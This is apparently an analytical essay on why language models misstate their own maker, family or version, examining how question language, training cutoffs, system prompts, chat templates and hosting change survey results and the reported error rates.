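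Product recommendations are a looser parallel. Amplifying gave three Beijing-made models identical software tasks in English and Chinese, and they chose different products depending on the language. Some of the difference may arise because the Chinese answers named more tools on average (2.1, against 1.5 in English). TiDB, a Chinese-founded database used worldwide, was the choice in all 48 answers to two of the prompts, in both languages. If the same pattern holds for the names assistants give themselves, language should matter less for a name as widely known as ChatGPT.

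Claude Opus 4.8 is the clearest case in the identity surveys of the question's language affecting the answer. It called itself DeepSeek, a mainland Chinese model, mainly in simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China. Claude Sonnet 4.6 may be another case. It failed 18 times in French and named Mistral, a French model, 18 times in total. These are probably the same answers, although its failures in Russian and German also add up to 18.

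Some models from Chinese makers also named local companies. For example, hy3-preview named the Russian search company Yandex 18 times and the Korean one, Naver, 13 times, and Doubao Seed 2.0 Code named Yandex 29 times. These answers were probably given to questions in Russian or Korean.

Models rarely name a local company such as Yandex, Naver, Sber or Mistral. Those four make up about 120 of the survey's 4,150 wrong names, or 3%, while OpenAI and Anthropic make up about two thirds. MiniMax M3 identified itself correctly every time in nine languages but gave 41 wrong answers in French. It named Anthropic 40 times and OpenAI once, and never named Mistral, which is French. In the 190-model sweep, an Anthropic model called itself DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, when asked in Russian.

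Weak name training therefore seems to explain more of the failures among models from Chinese makers, while local text explains a smaller number of striking cases, including Opus 4.8. The two can also work together, since a model that hasn't been firmly taught its own name may give whichever rival name the context suggests.

### How to tell the explanations apart

The share of right answers alone can't separate them. Suppose that in a given language a model's own name has strength *a* and all its rivals' names together have strength *b*. Leaving out abstentions, the share of right answers is:

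$$\text{share right}=\frac{a}{a+b}$$

If *a* and *b* are equal, the model is right half the time. Tripling *a* or cutting *b* to a third raises the share to 75%. Either adding name lessons in Korean or having less text about ChatGPT on the Korean web would therefore produce the same improvement.

The mix of wrong names contains more information. If only *a* changes between languages, the model should make more errors in some languages than in others but name the same rivals in the same proportions. If local text matters, the proportions should shift, with more Yandex in Russian and more Naver in Korean. ZenMux already has the answers needed to test this and could publish each model's wrong names separately for each language. The most useful model would be hy3-preview, which made hundreds of errors and named dozens of makers.

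DeepSeek's own models are a poor choice for this test because they could name their maker correctly without being specifically trained to. V4.1 Flash gave the right maker in 47% of its answers in simplified Chinese and no more than 10% in any other language. That looks like the result of training on its name in Chinese, but if Chinese text can lead Claude to call itself DeepSeek, it can lead a DeepSeek model to do the same. Models from a maker that few people write about, such as inclusionAI, don't have this problem.

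A training experiment would give stronger evidence. Olmo 3 would suit it because its training data are public. Researchers could count how often each assistant's name appears in the pretraining text in each language, then ask the base model who it is in those languages. If the text in each language matters, the base model's answers should follow the counts. Researchers could then train two copies of the model, one on examples that teach its name only in English and the other on the same number of examples spread over ten languages. If the second copy named itself correctly much more often in Korean, the first explanation would have strong support, since both copies would have learned from the same Korean pretraining text.

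An easier test would separate the language of the question from the language of the answer. Researchers could ask Opus 4.8 in simplified Chinese to reply in English, and then do the reverse. This would show whether reading Chinese is enough to make the model name DeepSeek or whether it has to be writing Chinese, though it wouldn't settle which explanation is right.

All these tests need several wordings in each language. With a single translated question, a survey can't separate the effect of the language from the effect of the phrasing, and a phrase that sounds natural in English may sound odd in Korean. MiniMax M3's trouble in French could come from one unlucky wording. *RealityTest* (2026), the benchmark behind AISI's figures on whether models admit to being AI, asked 784 people from 49 countries how they would find out whether they were talking to an AI. It collected 3,152 written and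 spoken questions in English, Spanish, Mandarin, Hindi and French, and every question in the benchmark came from a fluent speaker of the language. A survey of model names could collect its questions in the same way.

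## Models that know their family but not their version

Claude Opus 5.5 named Anthropic in every answer it gave in ZenMux's survey, in all ten languages. But ZenMux marks only the maker, and the same model might have failed a survey that required the version. In December 2026, the latest Claude and OpenAI models named the right family when Variengien asked them, but could not identify their tier (Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, for example) or their version (Opus 5 or Opus 5.5).

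The question was "Which AI model do you think you are?", sent through OpenRouter with no system prompt. Models could make several guesses and give each one a probability, and the probabilities didn't have to add up to one. Suppose Opus 5.5 gave 0.6 to Claude Opus 4.5, 0.5 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.1 to GPT-5. Dividing by the total of 1.2 gives the Claude family 92%, the Opus tier 50% and the correct version 0%. This calculation only works if the guesses don't overlap, as they would if a model gave 0.95 to "Claude" and 0.3 to "Claude Opus 4.5".

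A model that is asked to guess its version and puts some weight on the wrong one also misleads people less than a model that wrongly and flatly introduces itself as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Why the version is harder than the family

Some gap of this kind is expected. Anthropic has used the name Claude for years, so a new model has plenty of text about Claude to learn from, and training examples that teach the name can be reused from one version to the next. Each version's own name is new, and people wrote nearly all of the pretraining text before the model existed, so the versions described in that text are mostly the model's predecessors.

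In *Know Thyself?*, GPT-5 had to choose the author of a text from a list that included "gpt-5". In one case, it dismissed that option in its reasoning as not real because OpenAI hadn't released GPT-5 yet. That was presumably true when people wrote its training text.

Users report similar errors. On the forum of the code editor Cursor, condor (2025) wrote that Claude 4, without a system prompt, misstated its version in about 30% of tries, and that it fell back on Claude 3.5 because "Claude 4" wasn't yet a concept on the internet. *Claude Opus shows as "Claude Sonnet 4" when asked about model identity*, a post by ihssmaheel on a Google developer forum, describes an Opus model that gave the wrong tier as well, calling itself Sonnet 4 in the coding tool Antigravity. Both reports are anecdotal, and in the second the app may have affected the answer.

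Models can also replace newer version names with older ones when the task has nothing to do with their own identity. Another post on that Google forum describes a Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, that changed "Sonnet 5" to "Sonnet 3.5" and "Opus 4" to "Opus 3" while cleaning up speech transcripts. If a model "corrects" an unfamiliar version name that somebody else has used, it's not surprising that it would fail to produce its own.

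Tiers may also be hard to tell apart because models in a family can share training. In *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines*, Shankar (2026) speculates that AI companies often distill one post-trained model into the smaller members of a family, and that all of Anthropic's models from Opus 4.7 onwards, up to August 2026, came from a single pretraining run. If they did, their pretraining can't have taught each of them a different version name, and any difference would have to come from later training or the system prompt.

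### What nobody has tested

The usual explanation is that a model can't learn its version because its maker chooses the name after training. APIYI, a company that resells access to models, states this as fact without giving evidence. It also has a commercial reason to reassure customers, who might otherwise suspect they had paid for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and received Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Even if a developer settles on a model's name late, it may still have time to teach it to the model, because post-training is the last stage. Ai2 taught Tülu its name with just 24 short conversations, and a developer could presumably add a few that mention the version shortly before release. Perhaps developers don't bother because their apps supply the version anyway; Anthropic's chat prompt has even listed the exact identifiers of its current models. If so, developers could easily teach models their versions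 but choose not to.

The forum report about Claude 4 doesn't fit the simple explanation very well either. If about 30% of the answers were wrong, some of the rest may have given no version, as Claude Opus 4 did when Willison asked it. But if any correctly said "Claude 4", the model must have learned the name from something other than the pretraining text, which didn't contain it.

If old text causes the errors, models should almost always mistake themselves for earlier versions, most often the most discussed ones. If a model is trained on later text, with no new training about its name, the versions it wrongly names should be more recent too. The anecdotes fit these predictions, but a proper test would need two models that differ only in the date when their pretraining text ends.

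### Estimating their own ability

Variengien also asked models to estimate their own scores on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale for comparing models over time. Recent models underestimated their scores. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates, although Fable is Anthropic's tier above Opus and Haiku is its small, fast tier.

This may be largely the same error in another form. A model that knows it is Claude but not which Claude has little to base an estimate of its abilities on except what it has read about Claude models in general. Since that text describes older and weaker models, the estimate will tend to be too low, and about the same for Fable and Haiku. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), which covered twelve models from six laboratories, likewise found that models describe themselves in generic terms, with no sign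 that more capable models do better.

In a follow-up test, Variengien gave models free access to the web and let them write code to measure their own abilities, but their views of themselves barely changed. Variengien finds this striking because these models have been through millions of rounds of training on very hard tasks, yet seem to retain no memory of what they can do. The suggested explanation is that a model's picture of itself comes mostly from text about earlier AI models, and much less from its own behaviour.

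That is plausible but not established. The test may have been too hard to learn from. To turn success on a coding problem into a score on Epoch AI's scale, a model has to know how other models would have done on the same problem. A problem that the model can invent and mark by itself may also be too easy to separate strong models from weak ones. A better test would show each model its actual results on standard benchmarks, alongside those of named older models, and check whether its estimate changed.

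### Reasoning from the training cutoff

Most of the change that Variengien did see came instead from models that worked out their training cutoff, the date at which their knowledge ends, and inferred that they must be a model released after it.

By default, a model tends to behave as if the present were the moment its training text ended. Shankar asked models for today's date and found that their answers roughly followed the cutoffs estimated from their knowledge of news events. Such a model will treat the newest Claude in its training text as the newest there is. It can correct this by inferring that, because companies release models after their training text ends, it can't be any version that came out before its cutoff. This inference is sound, but it doesn't identify which later version the model is.

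It still has to choose among the later ones, and the cutoff may not help with that. For two candidate versions *v₁* and *v₂* and a cutoff *c*, Bayes' rule gives:

$$\frac{P(v_1\mid c)}{P(v_2\mid c)}=\frac{P(c\mid v_1)}{P(c\mid v_2)}\times\frac{P(v_1)}{P(v_2)}$$

If both versions have the same cutoff, the first fraction on the right is 1 and the odds between them don't change. Shankar estimates that all Anthropic models from Opus 4.7 to Opus 5 have the same cutoff.

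Looking up the official cutoff dates could make a model more likely to mistake its version. Anthropic gives May 2026 as the cutoff for Opus 5, but in Shankar's multiple-choice quizzes about daily events, Opus 5 seemed to know no more than models with a January cutoff. If that's right, a copy of Opus 5 that tested its own knowledge and compared the result with the published dates would have good reason to conclude that it was an older model.

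Shankar had to leave OpenAI's recent models out of the date test because OpenAI's API adds the current date to every request, even when the researcher leaves the system prompt empty. If that date is December 2026, the model already has a strong hint that it is newer than its training text suggests.

### Recognising their own writing

In principle, a model could also identify itself by its style. *AwarenessBench* (2026) describes self-recognition as attributing authorship without any memory of writing the text, so the model has to rely on regularities in the writing. *Know Thyself?* shows that this works badly in practice, even for models that can name their family.

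Each of the ten models wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, in response to 20 prompts for stories, technical explanations and opinion essays. Every model then judged all the texts. In the first task, it answered yes or no to whether it had written each one. Always answering no would score 90%, since each model had written only a tenth of the texts, and no model beat that score. Average accuracy was 82.1% for the short texts and 72.3% for the long ones, although longer texts ought to contain more clues.

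Most models usually denied having written the texts. GPT-5's reasoning shows one motive for this, which is that it's unwise to claim authorship without being certain. GLM-4.5 claimed to have written nearly half of all the texts.

In the second task, the models chose each text's author from a list of all ten models. They were right 10.3% of the time for one set of texts and 10.9% for the other (the paper is inconsistent about which is which), compared with 10% for random guessing. With 10,000 answers per set, the extra 0.9 points might not be pure luck, but they are far too few to be useful. The models named a GPT or Claude model in 94% to 98% of their answers, although those models had written only 40% of the texts. GPT-4.1 consistently named itself, but this is hardly recognition, because models picked GPT-4.1 disproportionately often whoever the author was.

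The list's use of exact version names probably contributed to GPT-5's failure, since GPT-5 rejected its own version name. But the seven models from other makers needed to know only their family to find the right entry, because only OpenAI had more than one model on the list. When asked "Who are you?" ten times each, every model except GLM-4.5 gave the right family every time. GLM-4.5 called itself Claude in five of its ten answers.

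The models' written reasoning points to another cause. They tended to treat GPT, Claude and sometimes Gemini as the top tier and to credit them with anything well written. In one case, GPT-5 attributed a text to Claude because of the phrase "not merely X but Y", but the text was by Gemini, which used "not merely" more than any other model.

Other studies are less negative. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the earlier dispute, in which Panickssery and colleagues found some ability to recognise one's own text, while Davidson and colleagues found that models simply chose the answer they thought best. Newer work suggests that models may respond to their own text without being able to report that it's theirs. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) measured the entropy of models' predictions, which is low when a model gives most of the probability to a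 few continuations and high when it spreads it widely:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

Two equally likely continuations give an entropy of 1 bit, and eight give 3 bits. Entropy was lower when a model read its own text than when it read another model's, even when both models had been told to write as a pirate.

*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) looked at whether models recognise their own earlier messages within a conversation. Some did, but six others didn't, even though they had the internal signal that recognition depends on.

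Even perfect recognition of its own writing would not give a model its version name. The model would also need training text that links that style of writing to a particular product, and for a new version, no such text exists when pretraining ends.

### One model marked at four levels

Suppose Claude Opus 5.5 gives the following 100 answers without a system prompt. The numbers are invented.

- "An AI model made by Anthropic": 8
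- "Claude": 52
- "Claude Opus": 6
- "Claude Opus 5.5": 4
- "Claude Opus 4": 10
- "Claude 3.5 Sonnet": 20

If a survey accepts "Claude" as naming Anthropic, the results are:

| Level | Right | Not stated | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Family | 92% | 8% | 0% |
| Tier | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Version | 4% | 66% | 30% |

The same answers score 100% if a survey grades the maker and 4% if it grades the version. At the version level, 30% of the answers are wrong if "Claude" on its own counts as an abstention, and 96% are wrong if the survey requires the full name. The 190-model sweep, which compares family names, would record no errors for this model. Li and colleagues, who count GPT-4 calling itself GPT-3 as confusion, would classify the model as confused if it mentioned Claude 3.5 Sonnet even once.

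## How system prompts and hosting change the answer

The Claude models that couldn't tell Variengien their version would probably do better in Anthropic's own app, where the system prompt supplies it. A survey result only holds for the set-up that produced it, and there are four to keep apart:

- No system prompt. Variengien and both LessWrong sweeps tested models this way.
- A generic system prompt, such as "You are a helpful assistant". Krishna and Jain used this line with several of their questions.
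- A system prompt that states the model's real identity. Chat apps commonly do this, but none of the large surveys did it on purpose.
- A system prompt that assigns another identity, as in the July 2026 test that told Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was Kimi.

ZenMux doesn't state which set-up it used, so its results could belong to any of the first three.

Testing without a system prompt is the best way to learn what training taught a model about its name. It also shows what users would see in an app whose developer didn't write a prompt. It doesn't show what people see in ChatGPT or the Claude app, so a model with a poor score in these tests may introduce itself correctly to nearly all its users.

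### What one line can do

Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, found the effect of the system prompt by accident. In their word-association task, a model gets two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and a list of pleasant and unpleasant words, and writes one of the names next to each word. A model that always puts its own name with the pleasant words and its rival's with the unpleasant ones scores 100%, and one with no preference scores 50%.

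GPT-4o strongly favoured its own name on the ChatGPT website. The preference disappeared when the model was used through the API, although it was supposed to be the same model apart from its tools and OpenAI's instructions. Lehr and colleagues then added one line to the system prompt.

| How they reached GPT-4o | GPT over Gemini | GPT over Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Website | 98% | 90% |
| API, no system prompt | 53% | 51% |
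| API, "you are ChatGPT" | 94% | 91% |
| API, "you are" the rival | 0.2% | 0.4% |

They also ran the task with pronouns in place of pleasant and unpleasant words. When the system prompt told GPT-4o that it was ChatGPT, it matched GPT with words like "I" and "me", and Gemini with words like "they", in 98% of cases. When the prompt told it that it was Gemini, the rate fell to 6%. Gemini 2.0 Flash moved less, from 81% to 44%.

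The prompt "You are not ChatGPT" often pushed the model towards the rival, even though it contains the same name as "You are ChatGPT", so mentioning the name wasn't enough to produce the preference. The effect also appeared with Kingo, a made-up model, and in four open-weight model families.

Lehr and colleagues measured word associations and didn't count answers to "Who are you?" under each prompt. But if one line can lower the association with "me" from 98% to 6%, it can probably change the stated name too.

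### Prompts that the researcher didn't write

A model may receive a system prompt even when the tester leaves it empty, because a host or router may add one that supplies or masks the model's name. *The Identity Crisis* (Liang, 2025), a blog post from a company that sells model-testing software, reports that OpenRouter did this openly. OpenRouter added a default system message with the model's name because users had complained that models misidentified themselves.

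That default no longer seems to apply everywhere. Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, asked models on OpenRouter for today's date without a system prompt and recorded how many input tokens each request cost. GPT-4o's 12 tokens leave hardly any room for a hidden introduction. Some other models cost far more:

| Model | Billed input tokens |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12 |
| Kimi K3 | 90 to 93 |
| MiniMax M3 | 181 |
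| Grok 4.5 and 4.6 | 211 |
| Palmyra X5 | 243 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1,247 |

Differences in how models split text into tokens can't explain a hundredfold gap. Grok 4.7's count was 1,235 tokens higher than GPT-4o's on every message, and most of the extra tokens came from a cache, so they are evidently the same text each time. Outsiders can't read this text, and Parikh couldn't determine whether OpenRouter or the model's maker had added it.

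A hidden system prompt could explain why Kimi K3 stopped calling itself Claude within three days in July, since a company can add one in minutes, while retraining a large model takes longer. However, Parikh's count dates from October, so the hidden text may not have been there in July. Part of the surplus may also be K3's ordinary formatting.

A hidden prompt added by the host could also have affected ZenMux's results. ZenMux lists MiniMax as the host for MiniMax M3 and xAI as the host for Grok 4.7. If these companies add such a prompt, the models' scores of 96.3% and 94.3% correct reflect the model and the prompt together. A prompt that named MiniMax would help explain M3's high score, but it would make the model's trouble in French even harder to explain.

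### The token-count test

The usual way to detect hidden text is to send a very short message and look at the bill:

$$\text{hidden tokens}=\text{billed tokens}-\text{message tokens}-\text{formatting tokens}$$

"Hi" is normally one token, and the markers that separate messages add a few more, hence the larger sweep's limit of ten.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, used a more exact version. They calculated on their own computers how many tokens each message should take in a model's official format, then compared this with the number billed by 75 endpoints on OpenRouter (an endpoint is one model at one host). The two differed at 44% of the endpoints. This figure includes endpoints that billed too few tokens or a different number each time, so it is not the share with hidden prompts. Only nine endpoints (12%) consistently billed the same number of extra tokens. Four of them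 added 25, 12, 7 and 6 tokens, and the other five added one each.

These small surpluses expose a weakness in the ten-token limit. If "hi" should take five tokens with formatting, a host could add five more and still pass, and "You are Olmo." is about that long. One extra token is too little to tell a model its name, but six or seven might be enough.

A second weakness is that hosts don't always bill for the text they add. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.5 and Muse Spark 1.3 all gave Parikh the correct date twice, although each request was billed as only 11 or 12 tokens. The models must have been given the date somehow, and they could be given a name the same way. GPT-5.5 probably isn't, since it named no maker in a third of its English answers to ZenMux.

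Sending a system prompt can remove a host's hidden one. One endpoint for Kimi K2.5 billed 19 tokens more than other hosts, but the surplus fell to one token when Parikh sent a system prompt, presumably because that prompt replaced the host's default. The surplus remained at two other endpoints. So a survey that sends "You are a helpful assistant" may remove the hidden prompt at one host but only add to it at another.

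Finally, the test raises false alarms. The official format for Llama models from version 3.1 onwards can insert a knowledge cutoff and today's date. Wang and colleagues left these out of their expected token counts because hosts may legitimately omit them. A fixed limit of ten tokens would therefore probably reject a host that used the format exactly as Meta published it.

### What happens to the excluded models

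The March sweep dropped 25 models because they had no clean host. These included Grok 4 and 4.1, MiniMax M1 to M2.5, ByteDance's Seed models and GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight family. In the larger sweep, 58 of 238 models failed the token check. The ten open-weight models that the researchers ran themselves appear to come from those 58, which would leave 48 untested.

These losses make the shares uncertain. The March share of 37% would fall to 30% (38/127) if none of the 25 excluded models would have given a wrong name, and rise to 50% (63/127) if all of them would have. For the larger sweep, where the share was "about 60%", the same calculation gives a range of 48% to 68%.

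The excluded models are probably not a random selection. A company whose model often gets its name wrong has reason to add a prompt that corrects it, so exclusion might remove some of the models with the highest error rates. MiniMax-M2.5, which had the highest error rate in Krishna and Jain's test, was missing in March. But Grok was missing too, and Grok-4.1-fast made no errors in their test. They ran that test through OpenRouter, so hidden text may have helped Grok. Any such text evidently didn't help MiniMax much, unless Krishna and Jain's own system prompts had replaced it.

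Exclusion may also tilt the samples towards open-weight models. Several companies often host the same open-weight model, and only one of them has to pass the test, while a closed model may be available only from its maker. GPT-OSS was excluded even though anyone can host it. Liang mentions in a note that its official format has a field for telling the model who it is, which may explain the exclusion. If so, the test excluded GPT-OSS for something OpenAI built into it rather than something a host added.

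### Default lines in chat templates

An open-weight model comes with a chat template, a short program that turns the separate messages of a conversation into the single text that the model reads. Some templates insert a system prompt if the developer hasn't written one. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us*, a post on the main site for sharing open-weight models, describes such defaults as fairly common and gives the line that Qwen2.5 uses:

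> You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant.

The exact rule matters for surveys. In a copy of the template on Hugging Face, the program checks whether the first message is a system message. If it is, the program uses that message, whatever it contains, and otherwise it inserts the default. An empty system message therefore has a different effect from no system message at all:

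| What the researcher sends before the question | What Qwen2.5 reads before the question |
|---|---|
| Nothing | That it is Qwen, from Alibaba Cloud |
| An empty system message | An empty system message |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | Only that sentence |

With this template, a generic system prompt replaces the default one, which contains the model's name. A researcher who adds a generic prompt to make conditions more realistic could easily see more wrong names than with no prompt, and might blame the prompt's wording rather than the missing default.

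The default line also makes two earlier results harder to interpret. The instruct versions of Qwen2.5 had almost no counted errors under Lee and colleagues' jailbreak search, which suggested thorough post-training. But if the search sent its prompts as user messages through the standard template, the models were given their own name at the start of every conversation, which makes their resistance less impressive.

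The 190-model sweep found high error rates for Qwen2.5 models in Korean, Russian and Spanish. The default line identifying the model as Qwen is well over ten tokens long, so a host that used it should have failed the token check. Either the hosts had removed the line, or the researchers ran these models themselves. In the second case, the template would have inserted the line unless somebody turned it off, and the models would have called themselves something else in Korean even though the prompt identified them as Qwen.

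Qwen's documentation states that models from Qwen3 onwards have no default system message. In a comparison "without a system prompt", Qwen2.5 may therefore still be given its name, while Qwen3 is not.

### When the host changes the answer

The 190-model sweep also tested whether the host matters when all the hosts pass the token check. It ran Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 through Anthropic's own API, Anthropic's service on OpenRouter, and two cloud platforms that resell access to Claude, Amazon Bedrock and Google Vertex. Each model gave wrong names at about the same rate on the first three. On Vertex, Opus 4.8 gave significantly more wrong names (p < 0.01), while Sonnet 4.6 gave somewhat fewer, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.17).

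The Opus result is probably real, but the evidence is weaker than its p-value suggests. Comparing three alternatives with Anthropic's API for each of two models makes six comparisons, and the probability that at least one reaches p < 0.01 by luck is about 6% (1 − 0.99⁶). Opus 4.8 also gave wrong names only in Chinese, so if the comparison used the sweep's usual questions, the result depends on eight questions asked five times each. Answers to the same question tend to be similar, so these 40 answers contain less information than 40 independent ones.

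If the difference is real, Vertex may, for example, be adding text that doesn't appear on the bill or formatting the conversation slightly differently. Even a trivial change can matter. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a system message containing a single space changed the output of three of five small models enough that a standard statistical test classified them as different models.

Hosts may also differ in hardware or numerical precision. Small rounding differences change a model's choice mainly when two continuations are almost equally likely. This is roughly true of Opus 4.8 in simplified Chinese, where it gave its maker's name in two thirds of its answers to ZenMux. A difference such as a missing introduction on Vertex should also have hurt Sonnet 4.6, but Sonnet did slightly better there, if anything. Vertex can't explain the poor Chinese results in ZenMux's survey, because ZenMux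 reached Opus 4.8 through Anthropic's own service.

Sometimes the host isn't running the advertised model. Parikh audited 96 endpoints on OpenRouter by comparing their one-word answers to everyday questions with those of known models, and 92 matched the model they claimed to be. One endpoint that didn't match was listed as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick but called itself Gemma 4, a Google model, in two of three answers. The token counts it billed for all three test messages also matched Gemma 4's exactly. The host replied that it was serving Meta's official release, but didn't explain the token counts. Within a week, OpenRouter no longer listed the endpoint.

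An identity survey that used this endpoint would have recorded a Llama model calling itself Gemma, even though the answer was correct. The token check might not have caught the error, because the surplus over Llama's normal count was only three to five tokens. On the day of the audit, four of ten requests for Maverick that didn't specify a host were billed at Gemma's counts. The larger sweep fixed one host per model, which prevents this mixing but doesn't help if the chosen host serves the wrong model. Such cases seem to be rare. Of the other three mismatches, one was probably the right model with its reasoning turned off, and Parikh couldn't resolve the remaining two.

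### "You are Aria"

The Aria test assigns an identity in a milder way, through the user's message and with no system prompt. Its author asked models on LMArena, a site for comparing chatbots, "You are Aria, who are you?" Aria is the former name of the Opera browser's assistant, so the message in effect asked each model to pose as another company's product.

Eight of the ten models and modes took the name Aria. Four of them still named their real maker. Claude Opus 4.5 introduced itself as Aria from Anthropic, GPT-5.2 as Aria from OpenAI, and DeepSeek v3.2 and Ernie 5.0 also named their makers. The other four left the maker out. The author compares this to accepting a nickname, which seems right. A survey that scored names would count all eight as mismatches, while one that scored makers would count four correct answers and four abstentions.

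The two refusals came from Claude Opus 4.5 in its thinking mode and from Grok 4.1, which "corrected" the user by saying that Aria was a model from Anthropic. The author suggests that extended reasoning helps a model notice the inconsistency. This fits Opus 4.5, which accepted the name without thinking mode. But the fast reasoning version of Grok 4.1 accepted the name, while the standard version refused. GLM-4.7 and Ernie 5.0 also accepted it after reasoning at some length. There was apparently only one answer per model, so chance could explain much of the pattern.

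### The missing experiment

No published study seems to vary only the system prompt across many models and count the names they give. Lehr and colleagues come closest, but they measured associations and had no generic prompt. Parikh gave 14 models no system prompt, a generic one, and one that named the model Ava, but tested whether the models could still be identified from their one-word answers. Wang and colleagues compared an almost empty, a short and a long system message on five models, but looked at general text and the choice of software tools.

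The experiment would be simple to run. Researchers could repeat the 190-model sweep under all four conditions, using the same questions and clean hosts. They would need to record the full text that each open-weight model reads, to make sure a template doesn't add a default line in the "no system prompt" condition. That makes 190 × 320 × 4 = 243,200 answers. The 36,918 calls in Parikh's audit cost $7.20, and at that price the experiment would cost about $50. Answers to "Who are you?" are longer than one word and closed models are more expensive, but even at twenty times the price it would cost around $1,000.

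## Why the surveys report such different rates

The headline figures of the main surveys run from 8% to 82%, and no two surveys used the same set-up.

| Survey | Headline figure | Models | Questions | Answers per model | System prompt | What sorted the answers | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 26% | 27 | 77 | Up to 77, stopping at the first error | Not stated | A language model | Models that erred at least once |
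| March 2026 sweep | 35% or 37% | 102 | 32, in English and Chinese | 56 | None | Word search | Models that erred at least once |
| 190-model sweep | About 60% | 190 | 8, in 8 languages | 320 | None | GPT-4o-mini | Models that erred at least once |
| 190-model sweep | About 8% | 190 | 8, in 8 languages | 320 | None | GPT-4o-mini | Wrong answers |
| ZenMux | 8.2% | 48 | "Who are you?", in 10 languages | 1,000 or 1,100 | Not stated | Evidently a language model | Wrong answers |
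| Krishna and Jain | 82% | 16 | 12, mostly indirect | 90 or 120 conversations | Generic, or written for the prompt | Gemini 3.1 Pro | One model's conversations with a direct wrong claim |

The surveys tested different models, but that explains only part of the range, because rates also differ for the same model. MiniMax-M2.7 named a wrong maker in about 2.6% of its answers to ZenMux, but directly claimed a wrong identity in roughly 62% of its conversations with Krishna and Jain. Kimi K2.6 never named a wrong maker in 1,100 answers to ZenMux, but directly claimed a wrong identity in 11% of its conversations with Krishna and Jain. The services behind these names may have changed between the two tests, but differences in the prompts and follow-up questions are a more likely reason for gaps this large.

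### One set of answers, six rates

The choice of what to count can produce most of the range without any change in the models. These six rates all come from ZenMux's published results:

| What one counts | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Models that failed to name their maker at least once | 32 of 48 | 67% |
| Makers with at least one model that named somebody else | 13 of 20 | 65% |
| Models that named a wrong maker at least once | 26 of 48 | 54% |
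| Models that named a wrong maker in more than 5% of answers | 11 of 48 | 23% |
| Answers that didn't name the right maker | about 7,900 of 50,700 | 15.5% |
| Answers that named a wrong maker | 4,150 of 50,700 | 8.2% |

The 54% corresponds to the 190-model sweep's "about 60%", and the 8.2% to its 8%, so the two surveys are close on both measures.

We can also estimate the error rate per answer for the two older surveys. In the March sweep, reported in *Some models don’t identify with their official name*, the five worst models gave 102 wrong names. The fifth-worst gave nine, so the other 33 models that erred gave between one and nine each. The total is therefore between 135 and 399 wrong names in about 5,700 answers, or 2% to 7%. Li and colleagues must have recorded at least 160 errors. If every model answered every question once, that is at least about 8% of 2,079 answers, though some of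 those errors were vague self-descriptions.

The surveys that asked fairly plain questions all found error rates per answer in the single digits or not far above. This agreement is partly luck, because they tested different models and defined errors differently. The exception is Krishna and Jain, whose strict rates average more than 20% across the 16 models. Their prompts therefore drew out many more wrong names, though their sample also included many of the models most prone to giving them.

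### The chance of catching an error

A count of models that err at least once depends heavily on how often each model gets the chance. If a model gives a wrong name with probability *p* each time, independently, the chance of at least one error in *n* answers is:

$$P(\text{caught})=1-(1-p)^n$$

| True error rate | 56 answers | 77 answers | 320 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 7% | 27% |
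| 0.5% | 24% | 32% | 80% |
| 1% | 43% | 54% | 96% |
| 5% | 94% | 98% | nearly 100% |

If every model gave a wrong answer 1% of the time, the March sweep would report that 43% of models are confused, Li and colleagues' 77-question survey would report 54%, and the 190-model sweep would report 96%.

When the answers are public, researchers can easily correct for the difference in sample size by drawing 56 of a model's 320 answers at random and calculating how often such a draw would contain an error. Ecologists use this method, called rarefaction, to compare the number of species in samples of different sizes. If a model gave one wrong name in 320 answers, 17.5% of draws would include it. If it gave three, about 44% of draws would include at least one. Nobody seems to have published this comparison for the two sweeps.

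Temperature matters too. Both sweeps used 0.7, while Krishna and Jain used 1. Lower temperatures favour the likeliest continuation, so they suppress rare errors. Suppose a model is choosing between its own name and one rival's. Its odds at temperature *T* are its odds at temperature 1 raised to the power 1/*T*:

$$\text{odds}_T=\text{odds}_1^{\,1/T}$$

A model with a 10% chance of naming a rival at temperature 1 has only about a 4% chance at 0.7. A 1% chance shrinks to about 0.14%, and then even a set of 320 answers would include a rival's name only 36% of the time.

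### Errors that come in clusters

The formula for the chance of catching an error assumes that answers are independent, which they usually aren't. A model that misunderstands a question in Korean once will probably misunderstand it again.

In the extreme case, a model always gives the same answer to a given question in a given language, so repeating the question adds no information. In the 190-model sweep, each model received 64 combinations of question and language five times each, which would then count as 64 independent trials instead of 320. If the model fails on 1% of all such combinations, the chance of catching it falls from 96% to 47%. In the March sweep, which had 32 distinct prompts, the chance falls from 43% to about 28%. The March sweep had no Korean questions, so it could not catch a model that fails only in Korean.

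Clustering also makes the usual error margins too narrow. Claude Opus 4.8 named its maker in 74 of 110 answers to ZenMux in simplified Chinese, or 67.3%. The textbook 95% interval is:

$$0.673\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.673\times0.327}{110}}$$

This gives a range of about 58% to 76%, but only if the 110 answers are independent draws. ZenMux's answer-by-answer record for another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, is good evidence that they aren't. ZenMux collected that model's 110 answers per language in four batches of 10, 30, 30 and 40 between May 30 and June 1, 2026.

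The batches in ZenMux's *A field guide to frontier models* evidently used different wordings, although the paper describes the experiment as "one question". The English answers in the second batch are mostly one or two short sentences. In the last batch the answers are long, and the model denies that Claude is a persona covering some other model, so the question must have asked it to drop any persona and name what it really was.

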